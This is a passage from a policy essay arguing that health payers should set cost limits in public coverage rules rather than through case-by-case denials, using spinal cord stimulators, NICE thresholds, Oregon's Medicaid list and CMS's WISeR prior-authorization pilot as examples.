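Payers can fairly object that a ban on savings targets ignores their budgets. Premiums or taxes pay for every stimulator, and that money can't be spent on anything else. In its request for applications, CMS cites an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is wasteful. It also cites Medicare's advisory commission, which found between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion of low-value services in traditional Medicare in 2022. Even the higher figure is about half a percent of the $1.03 trillion spent by all of Medicare in 2023. The commission counts specific services that it can identify in claims, so the true amount is probably larger, but nobody knows by how much.

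A payer can consider cost openly by including it in public coverage criteria. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has long compared a treatment's price with the healthy life it adds, and for many years it generally supported treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per added year of full health. When the British government agreed in December 2025 to raise that range as part of a drug-pricing deal with the United States, the change was public, so people could dispute it.

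The best argument for openness is that it affects which patients go without. Suppose 1,000 patients meet the stimulator policy and a payer can afford 900 devices. It could raise the pain relief required in the trial from 50% to 55%, which might exclude the 100 patients who responded least. Or it could keep the policy and have reviewers wrongly deny about 110 requests. At the Medicare Advantage appeal and reversal rates for 2024, about ten of those patients would get their devices on appeal. Both methods stay within the budget, but under the second, the 100 patients who go without are mostly people who didn't appeal, and some of them may have had the most to gain.

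Publishing priorities also makes mistakes in them easier to fix. In 1990 Oregon ranked treatments for its Medicaid programme partly by cost, and a draft list put capping a tooth above removing an inflamed appendix. The list was immediately ridiculed, and the state rebuilt it. A reviewer who applied the same priorities to individual files without disclosing them could have continued for years.

The sociologist David Mechanic made the best case for leaving cost to individual review, arguing in 1995 that explicit rationing is too rigid for medicine. A rule requiring 55% relief would refuse a patient with 52% relief who could finally return to work, and approve one with 56% who noticed little difference in daily life. A clinician who knows both patients might make better decisions. Explicit limits are also hard to sustain politically, because the people they exclude can organize against them.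 The Affordable Care Act already bars Medicare from using a cost per year of healthy life as a threshold for coverage. If legislators won't ration in public, case review may be the only way left to restrain spending. CMS cites research in which Medicare Advantage members, whose plans use prior authorization widely, received 9.2% fewer low-value services than people in traditional Medicare.

Critics doubt that case review finds the right patients. Yaver argues that WISeR creates barriers for those who most need care, and finds it ironic that CMS announced the pilot within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to reduce prior authorization.

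Mechanic's argument supports clinical discretion well, but it assumes that the person using it is trying to direct limited money to the patients who will benefit most. A reviewer at a firm that earns a fee for each refusal has a different incentive, and savings in WISeR don't go to a patient with a stronger claim. A payer could keep much of the flexibility by publishing the 55% rule with an exception for patients who show a large improvement in function. It would have to budget for the exceptions, and some doctors would learn to describe every patient as qualifying for one.

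Cost can also be a factor in choosing which services to review. CMS chose services for WISeR partly because their volume or price was high enough to matter, and each had to cost more than reviewing a request for it. This choice determines which patients face a delay, so it needs a public explanation too. The clinician reviewing a request for a stimulator, however, doesn't need to know its price.
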